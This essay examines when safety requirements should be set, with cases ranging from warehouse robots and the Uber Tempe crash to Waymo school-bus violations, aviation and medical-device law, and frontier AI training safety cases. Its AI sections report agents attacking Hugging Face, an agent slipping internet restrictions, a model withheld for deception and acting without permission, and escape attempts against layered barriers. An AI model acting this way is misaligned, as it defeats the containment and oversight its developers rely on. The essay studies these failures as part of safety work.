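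The cost of setting a goal late depends on what has to change. Lowering the robot's top speed is cheap at any point in the project. Adding images of kneeling workers is moderately expensive, because engineers have to collect and label them, retrain the detector and repeat the tests. Moving the shelves or replacing every camera may cost more than the robots. A sensible team would first settle the goals that affect shelves and cameras, and could safely leave many software details until later.

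It is harder to establish whether early safety work saves money overall. The 1984 study that Jones quotes puts a typical safety programme for a major aircraft at $5 million to $10 million over ten years, and calls it worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a single aircraft, when an Apache helicopter cost $15 million. This is a break-even calculation and doesn't show that the programme prevents a loss. Jones tried to measure the return for naval aircraft but couldn't because the contracts did not list safety as a separate cost. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, the slides for her 2018 paper, Leveson calls the data on her own method's return "limited but mind blowing". The limits of the data should carry more weight than how impressive the results look.

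### Accidents that begin in the requirements

Some of the strongest evidence for setting requirements early comes from errors made without them. Lutz's study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft traced safety-related software errors mainly to gaps in the requirements and misunderstood interfaces. Using reports written during integration and system testing, she classified each error, then worked back to the mistake that had produced it and to flaws in the way people had worked. Unlike a count of bugs, this method can show where errors start.

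The study's sample is also biased toward requirements errors. Programmers had already tested individual modules, and had presumably removed many simple coding mistakes, before Lutz's reports began. Errors in the requirements survive such tests, because a module that follows a wrong requirement still passes, so they were bound to make up a larger share of the errors that remained. Both spacecraft also came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the study covers errors found in testing, not errors that caused accidents. It is good evidence that ordinary testing lets flawed requirements through, but weaker evidence about their share of all errors.

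The Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* looked at incidents that had actually happened. Its investigators took 34 incidents involving control systems in various industries and assigned each a primary cause, according to the phase of the system's life in which the trouble began:

| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
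| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The executive warned against generalising from so few cases. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, which they were not, the true share for specification could lie anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. Still, specification accounted for about twice as many incidents as the next most common phase. The seven incidents that followed later changes deserve as much attention from anyone who retrains a model every month. A warehouse could write excellent requirements and lose their protection months later, when somebody updates the scheduling software without checking it against them.

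Any accident can look like a missing requirement afterwards. If a robot falls through a rotten floor, somebody will say that the requirements should have covered rotten floors. The category "inadequate specification" may therefore cover any accident. A stricter test is whether people could reasonably have named the hazard beforehand, as they could have before the death of Elaine Herzberg.

### The crash in Tempe

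On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 miles per hour, the car was then some 110 metres away, and hard braking could have stopped it within about 30 metres. The software changed its classification of her several times, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine from her movement that she was crossing. The investigators wrote that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

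The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response and left the human operator to intervene in the meantime. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because its rules allowed maximum braking only when it could still avoid the collision. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

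The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, among other factors. A requirement about pedestrians would not have stopped her from using her phone. But Uber was relying on the operator to handle whatever the software could not, and had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

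It was foreseeable before the crash that people would cross the road away from crossings. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur away from intersections, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator. An analyst with a list of road users could have written on the first day of the project that the car must not hit a person anywhere on the road. That requirement alone would not have enabled the software to recognise a woman with a bicycle, but it would have given testers a reason to push a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of a closed track. It would also have given engineers a reason to ask what happened to the software's record of a person's movement when it reclassified them. The one-second delay would then have been recognisable as a conflict between the constraint against hitting people and the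 constraint against braking unnecessarily. Uber's engineers settled that conflict in the software, and the person who was meant to intervene was looking elsewhere.

### Criteria written after the machine exists

Suppose the warehouse buys its robots first and then finds that the detector misses a worker in 1 of every 2,000 encounters. The manager who then writes the acceptance criterion knows that requiring 1 in 18,000 would delay opening by months, while accepting 1 in 2,000 would let the warehouse open on Monday. Even an honest manager could find good reasons to accept 1 in 2,000.

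This is plausible, but direct evidence from engineering is scarce. A proper test would compare similar projects that fixed their criteria before and after building, and no such comparison seems to exist. The evidence is mostly testimony from engineers. Leveson uses a colleague's phrase, "cosmetic system safety", for work in which analysts attach numbers to properties that nobody can quantify, and the numbers always seem to support the target. She also describes safety engineers who are still busy with their analyses while system engineers settle the design without them. By the time the results arrive, the only decision left is whether to approve the design, and everyone involved wants to approve it. Her account draws on decades of watching such projects, but she gives no count of them.

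Medical trials provide some quantitative evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed too. For example, ordinary care improved, which makes a new treatment's advantage harder to show. Still, the fall from 57 to 8 per cent is large, and it is what one would expect if researchers had previously been free to choose the outcome that looked best.

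Criteria can also drift after they are set. In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman described how this happened with the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When one flight eroded a seal to a third of its radius, officials argued that this left a safety factor of three, because in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and that nobody could infer safety from it. He thought the criteria changed subtly, through arguments that seemed logical, so that flights could be certified in time.

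Setting a criterion early did not save the Challenger crew, so it does not guarantee safety. But Feynman could identify the drift only because he knew what the designers had originally required. If NASA had written its standard after the first eroded seals came back, erosion of "up to a third" might have looked like an ordinary engineering limit.

It can be reasonable to write criteria late, because people know more by then. The warehouse's first figure for lasting pain was only a placeholder, and a year of survey results would be a good reason to change it. Cost is also a legitimate consideration, since the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable depends on it. The danger is changing a limit without saying so. If the owner keeps the original limit on file and records the date, reason and approver for every change, workers can see whether the limit changed because of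 new evidence about shoulders or because the software could not meet it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with flashing red lights to stop before reaching it and wait until the bus moves, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the lights go out. Every state has a similar rule, and learner drivers study it, so a company that builds self-driving cars can find it without a hazard analysis.

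Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule against passing stopped school buses. In September 2025, one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. It noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the school year began, including five times after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district reported more violations after the update that the recall relied on, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt.

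The requirement was clear and came before the design, but it was still not met on the road. Waymo said that in the Atlanta case the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from that angle. If so, one weak point was the domain assumption that a car can see the signals whenever the law requires it to stop. A better requirement for the software would be to treat any stopped school bus as if children were getting off until the car has seen that the bus's lights are out. The car would then sometimes wait behind empty buses.

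A single awkward angle does not explain the Austin cases as easily. They show that a company can know a rule, change its software to follow it, and still find its cars breaking it. Reviewers cannot confirm by reading code that a learned component will recognise a stopped school bus, and a few successful tests are weak evidence that it will do so on other streets. Waymo's good average record did not rule out the problem either, because cars meet stopped school buses on only a tiny fraction of their miles. A fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do and still handle one dangerous situation badly.

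The early rule did make the failure easy to recognise. The district could count violations from its bus cameras, and nobody had to argue about whether passing a bus was acceptable. In Tempe, by contrast, investigators had to establish that the design had left out people who cross away from crosswalks.

Austin had no agreed rule for what should happen after a violation. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus pickup and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined because it was confident in its software. Before the first car arrived, the city, the state or the company could have decided how many illegal passes would suspend service during those hours and who would have the authority to restart it.

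## What cannot be specified before design

People in Austin knew what a stopped school bus was before the first driverless car arrived, but engineers of a new product often know less in advance. They may not know what the product can do, or what its users want from it, until they have built part of it. Software researchers have argued for decades that nobody can finish a specification before design begins. This is a serious objection to setting component requirements early, but a weaker objection to setting goals and constraints early. The objection is strongest for general-purpose AI models, which have no single use.

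### Why nobody finishes the specification first

Swartout and Balzer argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982) that some requirements can't be specified before design. Their example was a machine that sorts packages as they slide down branching chutes, with switches steering each one to its bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and a switch can't move while a package is passing through it, so a package that catches up with another may follow it into the wrong bin. A designer who notices this has to change the specification, perhaps to permit some misrouted packages as long as the machine reports them. Swartout and Balzer attributed such changes to physical limits and people's imperfect foresight.

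Nuseibeh's *Weaving Together Requirements and Architectures* (2001) describes a way of working, called "twin peaks", that accepts this. A team moves back and forth between requirements and architecture, adding detail to both, while keeping its description of the problem separate from its description of the solution. One reason to work this way is that customers often recognise what they want only when they see it. Another is that ready-made components limit what a customer can sensibly demand, as when a warehouse buys a finished detector.

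Parnas and Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986) that no project ever derives its design step by step from complete requirements. Customers don't know everything they want, many facts emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes. Parnas and Clements still wanted engineers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, including the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

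Tidy documents that show only the current version work well for a requirement such as the distance at which a detector must report a worker. For an acceptance criterion, such as the limit on lasting pain, the owner also needs a dated log of changes, because the tidy documents would hide them.

### What AI adds to the problem

Developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

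Interviews with developers suggest that this uncertainty is normal. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2025), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who build software around prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Even people who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable picture of how the model would behave, so they learned by trying things. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), which is closer to safety engineering, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed people in the Swedish car industry. Manufacturers and suppliers had trouble specifying training data and labels, partly because they lacked good measures of data quality. Both studies are small and describe what people do, and neither tests whether teams do better when they write their safety goals first.

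People also give tasks to AI because nobody can write rules for doing them. This is less of a problem for the warehouse's detector, because engineers can specify how far away it must report a person without defining a person in pixels. It is harder to write a requirement when the harm has no clear boundary. For example, if the warehouse adds a chatbot that answers workers' questions about shifts and injuries, "The chatbot must not discourage anyone from reporting an injury" is a sensible constraint. But if the chatbot advises a worker to wait a day and see whether the pain passes, two testers may disagree about whether it broke the constraint. A panel of nurses could grade a sample of conversations, but the requirement can't be more precise than the nurses' agreement with one another.

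Finally, uses change after release. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers have traditionally focused more on a single decision to deploy a system than on later updates. Developers of general-purpose AI update their systems much faster, and users can adapt the models themselves.

### Revising requirements under a fixed goal

Defenders of early goals can accept nearly all of this. They reply that people can settle goals and constraints early and still revise the component requirements as often as they like, provided they check each revision against those goals and constraints. A change in the robot's speed is a good test of this reply.

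Suppose that a year after opening, the owner wants the robots to travel at 2.5 metres per second instead of 2. An engineer follows the recorded links from the robot's speed to every requirement that relies on it, starting with the detector's. At the new speed, the robot needs 6.1 metres to stop safely for an approaching worker, up from 4.9. Workers come into view at 6.7 metres and the gap closes at 4.1 metres per second, so the detector has about 0.14 seconds to find them, enough for one image or sometimes two, down from five. If the detector misses a worker in 5 per cent of images and its errors are independent, it will fail to report a worker in time about thirty times a day instead of once in nine years.

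The engineer is not allowed to relax the goal, so another part of the design has to change. Brakes that slow the robot twice as hard would reduce the distance to 4.3 metres and again leave time for the detector's five images. But a forklift behind the robot is then more likely to run into it, so the engineer has to recheck that constraint and perhaps lengthen the following distance. Faster robots might also bring goods to the packers faster, which affects the constraint on the pace of work.

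Testers then repeat the tests whose results the change has made obsolete. They measure how the new brakes perform and check whether images blur more when the robot moves faster. Someone with authority to accept the risk approves the revision, and the log records the date and the reason. The owner might try the new speed on five robots for a month, with a simple way to return to the old speed.

The reply works in this case because the goal doesn't mention speed, brakes or images. If the goal had included "4.9 metres", changing the speed would have meant changing the goal too. The reply also depends on people doing the checks.

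Checks can also fail gradually if engineers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose they accept a retrained detector each month as long as it misses at most 5 per cent more workers than last month's. After a year, it could be missing 80 per cent more than the original, though every revision passed. They should compare each version with the original limit.

### When a discovery reopens the goals

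Some discoveries can't be handled by changing a component. How far back the engineers must go depends on what they have learned:

| Discovery | Example | What people must revise |
|---|---|---|
| A new cause of a known hazard | Reflective jackets dazzle the camera | The requirements for the detector or the lighting |
| A new hazard that leads to a listed loss | The robots' wheels polish the floor until workers slip on it | The constraints |
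| A loss that nobody listed | Managers use the robots' cameras to time toilet breaks | The goals |
| People whom the goal does not cover | The owner lets customers collect orders from the aisles | The goals |
| A criterion that does not protect people | Few workers report lasting pain, but shoulder injuries rise in the fourth year | The acceptance criteria |

The safety goal protects "a worker", so it doesn't cover customers, who are easy to overlook because the robots and their software would be the same as before. A four-year-old might sit down behind a trolley, but the detector's listed postures come from adults at work. Customers should stay out of the aisles until the owner and the people affected have agreed on a new goal and the engineers have met it. A system can usually keep running within its old operating domain while people reconsider its goals, but it should stop or slow down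 if the discovery means that it was already hurting people there.

The manager who wants to let customers in should not decide alone whether this is a new situation or a small extension of the old one. The workers' representatives or an outside safety engineer should also be able to reopen the goals.

### Limits on a model with no single use

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit how much force it applies on contact. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the main protection may be switching off its autonomy before they approach. A general-purpose language model has far more uses than this robot, and its developer will never hear of most of them.

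Developers therefore set limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies that contain these limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time of its review. Google DeepMind's policy uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protections.

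OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model that reaches it needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and a model that reaches it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI.

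Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must define measurable "risk tiers" for each major risk. The tiers are based mainly on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the developer's model has not yet reached. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

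The table lists these limits alongside a hazard-based goal and the safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 for its training runs.

| Limit | What it names | What it omits | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse's safety goal | A hazard, the people at risk and how often it may occur | People and uses that its writers did not foresee | The employer, within limits set by the state |
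| OpenAI's capability thresholds | What a model could help someone to do | The setting, slow harm and smaller harm | OpenAI |
| Risk tiers under the EU code | A capability linked to a large-scale risk | Most harm in a particular workplace or product | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | The risks of one training run | Use of the finished model | OpenAI |

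McDermid and colleagues compare DeepMind's capability levels to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine that bursts and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. They write that the levels are neither hazards nor failure modes. A model that can acquire computing power and run copies of itself might do great damage, but it might also search for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats. In the warehouse, a capability is more like the robot's weight, which isn't a collision but affects how badly one could injure someone.

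A large advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before anybody has thought of a use for the model. They also direct attention to disasters that no single customer would analyse. But they leave out how a model tends to behave. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A more capable model might not have had these behavioural faults.

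The thresholds also leave out most of the harm that safety requirements are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which fits an attack better than a gradual decline in users' health. The high threshold keeps attention on catastrophes, and OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller risks. But a hospital or warehouse that builds a product on an OpenAI model can't treat a result below the threshold as evidence that the product is safe for its patients or workers. It has to set its own goals, and it can do this more easily than OpenAI because it knows what the product will do and who will be nearby.

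### Thresholds that change

Developers have changed their thresholds. OpenAI's earlier framework listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks. In April 2025 the company removed it from the framework and chose to handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU's code, published three months later, nevertheless requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation.

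Under the same revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement would give outsiders something like the change log that a warehouse should keep. But whoever approves the change works for the company that gains from it, and a rival's lack of safeguards doesn't reduce the danger of OpenAI's own models.

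By August 2026, OpenAI regarded its safety rules as outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rewriting the rules does not necessarily weaken them. The company had also paused its largest planned training run of its kind while it strengthened its safeguards, so the prospect of reaching a threshold did delay training. Still, outsiders have little protection if the next rewrite weakens the rules.

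OpenAI has asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. On the company's behalf, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities. On 30 November 2026 the company went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

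One proposed measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives every correct next piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and better predictions bring the figure down towards 1. Perplexity is easy to compute during training, and companies could agree on the test text. But the figures aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different pieces, and no particular perplexity is dangerous in itself. Like a detector's mean average precision, it is only distantly related to harm. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations, which would have to connect the results to safety.

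### A training run is a particular use

A finished model may have many uses, but its training run has a specific operator, location and set of computers it can reach. People can therefore write hazard-based constraints for training much as they would for a warehouse.

Two incidents in 2026 gave OpenAI good reason to set safety requirements for training. In July, its agents (models that act through tools, for example by running programs) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, another agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.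 Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the argument can yet be as rigorous as in aviation.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect. This is a form of controlled revision, and it usefully adds a pause in training while people reconsider.

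The guidelines don't cover what happens after training, including internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much of that. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law. The framework's risk process applies to models in external use and, in some cases, internal use. A constraint that must hold from training to release therefore spans two documents, and somebody must check that both include it.

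In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also says that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. This last requirement is close to a true safety constraint because it describes a state that engineers can control, doesn't depend on how clever the model is, and can be tested. OpenAI tests it by having its strongest models try to reach the internet. September's query to a chatbot would clearly violate it, whether or not the query was harmless.

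A training run supplies the context that a safety case needs. But the case must also show that the system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and someone has to define that for harms that could be catastrophic. DeepMind's framework, for example, has a level of protection at which a safety case must show that incidents stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the gravest harms any number above zero is too many. They suggest setting a target for how often a safeguard has to intervene instead. The newsletter commentary independently makes much the same proposal, which is to count an attempt as an incident even if it was prevented.

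Counting attempts makes the claim testable. Suppose three barriers each stop 99 of every 100 escape attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds, which is too rare to measure directly. But testers can support the claim for one barrier by showing that it stops about 300 attempts in a row. The weak point is the assumption of independence, as with the robot's camera and laser scanner. If a single flaw defeats all three barriers, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. McDermid and colleagues therefore suggest using the established analysis of such shared failures to judge how strong an AI system's guardrails are.

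The commentator thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company carried out all of it, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, since the next incident may not be on it.

STPA, the hazard analysis method used for the warehouse, helps somewhat with this. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published scenario in which an AI company's internal agent might leak sensitive data. He listed unsafe control actions and worked out how some of them could arise. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended using it alongside capability thresholds. He demonstrated it on only one hypothetical deployment, so the paper shows that STPA can be applied to frontier AI but not how much it finds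 that other methods miss.

The automatic pause in OpenAI's guidelines shows how such an analysis might go. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the system pauses the training run. The pause is a control action, so analysts would ask what happens if it doesn't come, if it comes after the data has left, or if staff restart the run before they find the gap. A monitor that catches nearly every real problem will probably raise many false alarms too, and tired staff may learn to acknowledge alerts without reading them, which would keep the pause from triggering. Analysts can see this danger without knowing how capable the model is.

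### Thresholds for an agent, set in advance

Safety requirements are easier to specify in advance for an agent with a definite job than for a model without one. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), a University of Birmingham study, proposes a way to decide before deployment when an agent may continue alone, when it must stop and reconsider, and when a person must take over.

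Engineers begin with a model of the agent's goals and the obstacles to them. In workshops, they look for ways the agent could do its job and still harm someone. For each, they compare what the agent did with what it should have done, and call this comparison "regret". They then rank eight responses, from watching to calling the emergency services, and set the levels of regret at which the stronger responses become mandatory.

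While the agent works, a monitor tracks two signals. *Surprise* is a yes-or-no flag, raised when something happens that is too far from every outcome in the goal model. *Regret* is a score from 0 to 1:

regret = min(1, P × S / T)

P is 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S rises when people respond slowly, refuse or give up. T is the user's trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as regret builds up. At a score of 0.6, the agent must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safe mode. At a higher, critical score (0.8 in some simulations), it must hand over to a person.

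In the study's example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medicine, and the resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of 5. The score is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five. A sixth would push it over the threshold. The formula suits problems that build up gradually much better than sudden emergencies. If the resident fell after the first prompt, the score would be only about 0.18. Even if the sensors detected the fall, the rules as written would let the agent notify a caregiver but not call an ambulance.

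Almohammadi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100 random runs of 100 steps each. They focused on what happens when a sensor freezes and reports nothing unusual. A version that relied on surprise alone ended in "silent failure" in 96 per cent of runs, while the full method never did. The full method also reacted after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the surprise-only version.

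These differences are large but partly built into the test, because a method that relies only on a sensor is bound to do badly when the sensor is frozen. The failures were collapses of simulated trust, a quantity in the regret formula. The events were synthetic too, with a 70 per cent chance of friction with the user at every step. The simulation does show that the rules work as intended in a world that follows the formula, and that the threshold matters. At 0.7 all five formal safety properties held, but at 0.8 two of them failed in 99 per cent of runs.

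The other test used AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios in which someone asks an agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud. Almohammadi and colleagues applied their rules to the recorded responses of seven language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1 per cent of the scenarios without the rules and 90.9 per cent with them, or 14 more scenarios. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 95.5 to 100 per cent. The other five models changed by 0.6 percentage points or less. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens a model's safety training but can't replace it.

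It is at least as plausible that the difference comes from the grading and not from the models. The two models that improved are the only ones that the results table marks as graded by the tools they tried to use, which is how AgentHarm is meant to work, although the text says that only Claude was graded that way. For the others, the researchers sent the request as a chat message and searched the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". The score grows with each step an agent takes, so a single reply adds little to it.

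The rules also relied on information that an agent in use would have to work out for itself. The researchers set the score partly by the category of harm, weighting cybercrime much more heavily than copyright. All the reported scenarios were harmful, so the results don't show how often the rules would stop legitimate work. And because the researchers applied the rules to finished records, no agent had to respond to them. The study is evidence that engineers can write such thresholds in advance and compute them from logs, but not that the thresholds make anyone safer. Almohammadi and colleagues themselves call it initial feasibility evidence.

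Their method sensibly has engineers return to the goal model if the same kind of surprise keeps occurring, add the new obstacle and revise the agent's responses. Next, the team plans to have requirements engineers apply the method to logs from real deployments and compare its thresholds with their own judgement of what is safe.

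## What laws and standards require at the start of a project

Few laws require engineers to set limits on a system before they design it. Rules for aircraft and medical devices come closest to requiring this. The EU's AI Act requires a risk management process throughout a system's life, and new UN rules for driverless vehicles mainly require evidence before an authority approves a vehicle model. European machinery law, which would cover the warehouse robot, requires the manufacturer to assess the risk before designing the machine, but the authorities usually see the paperwork only after the design is finished.

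### Aircraft: hazards before architecture

Aircraft engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*. They list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing it on the ground, and ask what would happen if each one failed or activated at the wrong moment. They can do this before anyone has chosen a computer or a sensor. ARP4761A (2023), a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, places this assessment before engineers check whether a proposed architecture could be safe enough.

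The European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, gives each class of outcome a maximum frequency:

| Class | Typical outcome | Average limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |

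The regulator sets the limits, but the manufacturer proposes the hazard's class, and a mistake in the class can undo the benefit of starting early. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The domain assumption about pilots was false, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

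MCAS did not learn from data. For software that does, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on "learning assurance" in 2024. Under this approach, engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operating domain before they prepare the training data. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It is not binding, so for now an applicant has to agree with the authority on how to show that a learned component is safe.

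### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a risk management plan for each device. The plan must contain the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk, including criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The latter criteria suit learned components, whose rarest errors may never appear in a test.

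US law is stricter about the order of work. Since February 2026, the quality rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated another standard, ISO 13485 (2016). Clause 7.3.3 requires manufacturers to determine the inputs to a design, including safety requirements and the results of risk management, and then review and approve them. The inputs must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts. Manufacturers must also keep records, so FDA inspectors can check whether the requirements existed when design began. For years, the FDA cited companies for poor design controls under the earlier version of these rules.

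A device that uses machine learning may also need retraining after approval. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under FDA guidance first finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

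If the warehouse's detector were a medical device, such a plan could permit monthly retraining on new images of the same postures in the same lighting. It would specify the tests and the limit of 1 failure in 18,000 encounters for each posture, and the engineers would discard any version that didn't pass. A fixed limit prevents the gradual decline that could occur if each version were compared only with the previous month's. The plan could not cover use in aisles open to customers, because that would change the intended use.

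The FDA reviews the procedure but does not review later versions before they reach patients. If the manufacturer tests every version on the same images, it may gradually select models that do better on those images but not on others. A good plan therefore has to specify where new test data will come from.

### Machinery: assess, then design

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Articles 8 and 10 require manufacturers to meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in Annex III before they sell a machine or put it into service. A company that builds robots for use in its own warehouse also counts as a manufacturer.

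Annex III, Part B, point 1 requires the manufacturer to first have the risks assessed, to determine which requirements apply. The manufacturer must then design and build the machine to eliminate the hazards or, if that isn't possible, to minimise the risks, "taking into account the results of the risk assessment". The assessment covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Section 1.1.2 requires manufacturers to follow a version of the hierarchy of controls. The annex describes the process as iterative, so engineers may return to the assessment as the design develops.

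It doesn't require a numerical acceptance criterion. The manufacturer decides whether a risk needs reducing, aiming for a high level of protection. Some detailed requirements are absolute. Under section 1.2.1, errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations", however rare they are. A detector that fails in 1 encounter in 18,000 cannot meet that requirement by itself. Point 3 of the general principles relaxes this somewhat, because a manufacturer that cannot reach an objective with the current state of the art must come as close to it as possible. Adding the independent laser scanner is the safer way to comply.

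Section 1.2.1 also requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. Applying this requirement would have shown that the warehouse had no rule for a frozen camera.

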